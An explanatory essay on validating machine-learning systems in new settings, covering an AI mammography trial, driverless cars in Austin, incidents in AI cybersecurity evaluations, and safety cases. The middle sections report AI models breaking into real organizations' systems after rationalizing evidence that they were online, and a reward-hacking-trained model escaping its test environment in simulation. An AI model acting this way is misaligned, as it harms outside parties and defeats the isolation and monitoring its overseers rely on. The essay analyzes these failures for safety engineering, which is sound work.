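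Random assignment solves most of the problems in the sepsis and retina studies. It gave both groups the same mix of ages, clinics and equipment, apart from chance differences, so a difference in results must come from the new procedure.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Unlike an order for antibiotics, such a cancer can't appear just because the software raised an alert. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

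The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was at most 20% worse. The confidence interval ends at 18% worse, so the trial narrowly succeeded. It didn't show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no change. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports a 12% reduction as a finding.

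Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the false alarm rate stayed the same. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it. That matches the 29% increase reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, which also gives a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

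There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers detected would not have become interval cancers. Some might have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them early may have helped, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises in either case, so higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of a benefit than a clear drop in interval cancers would have been.

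Still, the result is good evidence that a learned system can work in routine care. The trial tested a whole procedure that used version 1.7.0 of the Transpara software and had at least one radiologist read every mammogram, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A country with different equipment, less experienced radiologists or a newer version of the software would need its own evidence.

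### Driverless cars in a new city

Serious crashes are so rare that driving in a new city provides very little evidence about their rate there. Suppose a fleet has had one serious crash per 10 million miles in its first city. The company sends 100 cars to a second city, where they drive 5 million miles in a year. If the crash rate is unchanged, the chance of a year without a serious crash is 61%. If the rate has doubled, the chance is still 37%. The cars would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash, which would take six years, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than in the first city.

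Pooling data from several cities gives a larger sample but can hide poor performance in a new city. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in four cities. Austin, the newest of the four, contributed a small share of those miles, so, as in the two-group example, the average could look good even if the cars did much worse there.

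Later that year, Austin's school district reported about twenty cases in which Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Waymo had driven in other cities for years, so its software may have failed to transfer to Austin, or an update may have introduced the fault everywhere. Austin's school buses also have cameras that record such violations, so a city without them would have reported fewer.

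Official crash data have a similar gap. A 2021 NHTSA order required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drove, so the crash counts alone can't be used to compare risk. A city with ten crashes could be no riskier than a city with two if its fleet is five times as large.

### AI agents in test environments

In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a sealed environment built by an outside partner. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

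To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that its released models have. This was safe only if the test environment was isolated, and nobody had verified that before the tests. Neither of the first two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

The company found the problem in six of 141,006 test runs. We can't treat this as a failure rate for other settings, because the runs were not independent. Four of the six used the same scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website.

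The causes are hard to separate. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it added that the models were also at fault because they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

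A separate incident supports the second view. When the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access during a test, the model took unauthorized actions there too. A false statement about the environment therefore can't be the whole explanation.

To test a possible cause, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the July cases.

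The company paused its external cybersecurity tests and then changed how it runs them. Testers must now check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts must set limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("you have no internet access"), so that a mistake about the environment doesn't remove the limit. A live monitor ends any run that goes outside its scope.

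### Which failures become public

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Anthropic acknowledged that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release.

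Finding these failures depended partly on events at another company. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had kept quiet about another incident until Reuters made it public.

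Published incidents give a lower limit on the number of failures, and a company that searches thoroughly for failures can look worse than one that doesn't search. But published tests of sepsis models may overrepresent hospitals where the model has problems, because a hospital that finds its model works as expected has little reason to publish.

### Operating domains and local validation

None of these systems came with a guarantee for its new environment. A common substitute is to limit the system's use to an operating domain, which is a written list of the conditions under which the developer claims it works. For a driverless car, the list might include mapped streets in one city, speeds up to 40 miles per hour and no snow.

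Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers of machine-learning systems to define the domain of conditions a system is designed for and to monitor whether inputs stay inside it. Monitoring checks the assumption that deployment inputs resemble the ones the developer tested. It works for conditions that someone thought to list and a sensor can measure. Snow is easy to list, but a developer might not think of local rules about school buses. In a vehicle, leaving the domain can trigger a fallback controller, which helps only if it still works outside the domain.

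Epic's rule about the first hour limits its system to a narrow operating domain, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The Thai system's quality filter narrowed its domain in the same way. Developers can reach a given accuracy more easily on a narrow domain, so users also need to know how many of their own cases fall outside it.

Local validation tests the system on data from the place that will use it. If the model is fixed and the cases are independent, the held-out guarantee applies again, now to the local distribution. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation for every hospital that adopts the sepsis model. A hospital can first run the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors, so that alerts don't influence the outcomes used to judge it. The four health systems couldn't run both models silently at the same time because they relied on the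 alerts for patient care.

A test result applies only to the version tested. In the United States, a medical-device manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates in advance. The plan has to describe the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test each one. These tests check whether an update still performs well on the manufacturer's data, but a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data still needs to test it locally.

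### Monitoring and staged release

Validation results can go out of date, so users also need to monitor the system. Monitoring inputs is quick and needs no labels, but it may not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, as in the study of sales orders during the pandemic.

Monitoring outcomes measures the error directly, but it takes longer when the outcome is rarer. MetroHealth had 1,850 scored sepsis cases in a little over a year, or about 100 every three weeks. If the share the model caught fell from 60% to 50%, the drop would be about two standard errors after 100 cases, so the hospital could notice it within a month. The hypothetical fleet in a new city would need years to detect a doubling of serious crashes. Engineers can instead count more frequent events such as hard braking, but they then assume that hard braking predicts crashes equally well in both cities.

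Staged release limits the damage while this evidence accumulates. A developer might give a system to 1,000 users, then 30,000, then everyone. If each user in the first stage completes one independent task and none leads to harm, the rate of harm is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. After a second stage without harm, it is below 0.01%. These figures apply to later users only if the early ones resemble them, and early users are often more expert and more cautious. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 harmful cases in 100 million tasks.

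### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the cybersecurity tests, the argument could have been that a model can attack only the machines it can reach, the test environment has no connection to the internet, and therefore the model can't attack real organizations. This logic is valid, but the environment did have a connection to the internet. Writing the argument down would at least have shown that the conclusion depended on a single unchecked claim.

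Additional safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the isolation fails in one run out of 1,000 and a monitor misses one attack in 20. If the failures are independent, a model that attacks whenever it can will get through in one run out of 20,000. If engineers switch off the monitor because they believe the environment is sealed, the rate rises to one in 1,000. The statement that the models had no internet access gave no independent protection, because it was based on the same mistaken belief as the rest of the test.

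A safety case also has to establish that each safeguard is running, because a safeguard that performed well in tests offers no protection where it isn't applied. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they didn't cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

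Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These reports serve a similar purpose to safety cases, and outsiders have begun to check them. The value of a check depends on how much access the reviewers have. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a later arrangement that gives METR's researchers much the same access to internal systems as employees.

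METR, which had access to extensive private data, also checked Anthropic's claims about AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review came out on November 5, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A report on the mid-July models could not have covered them.
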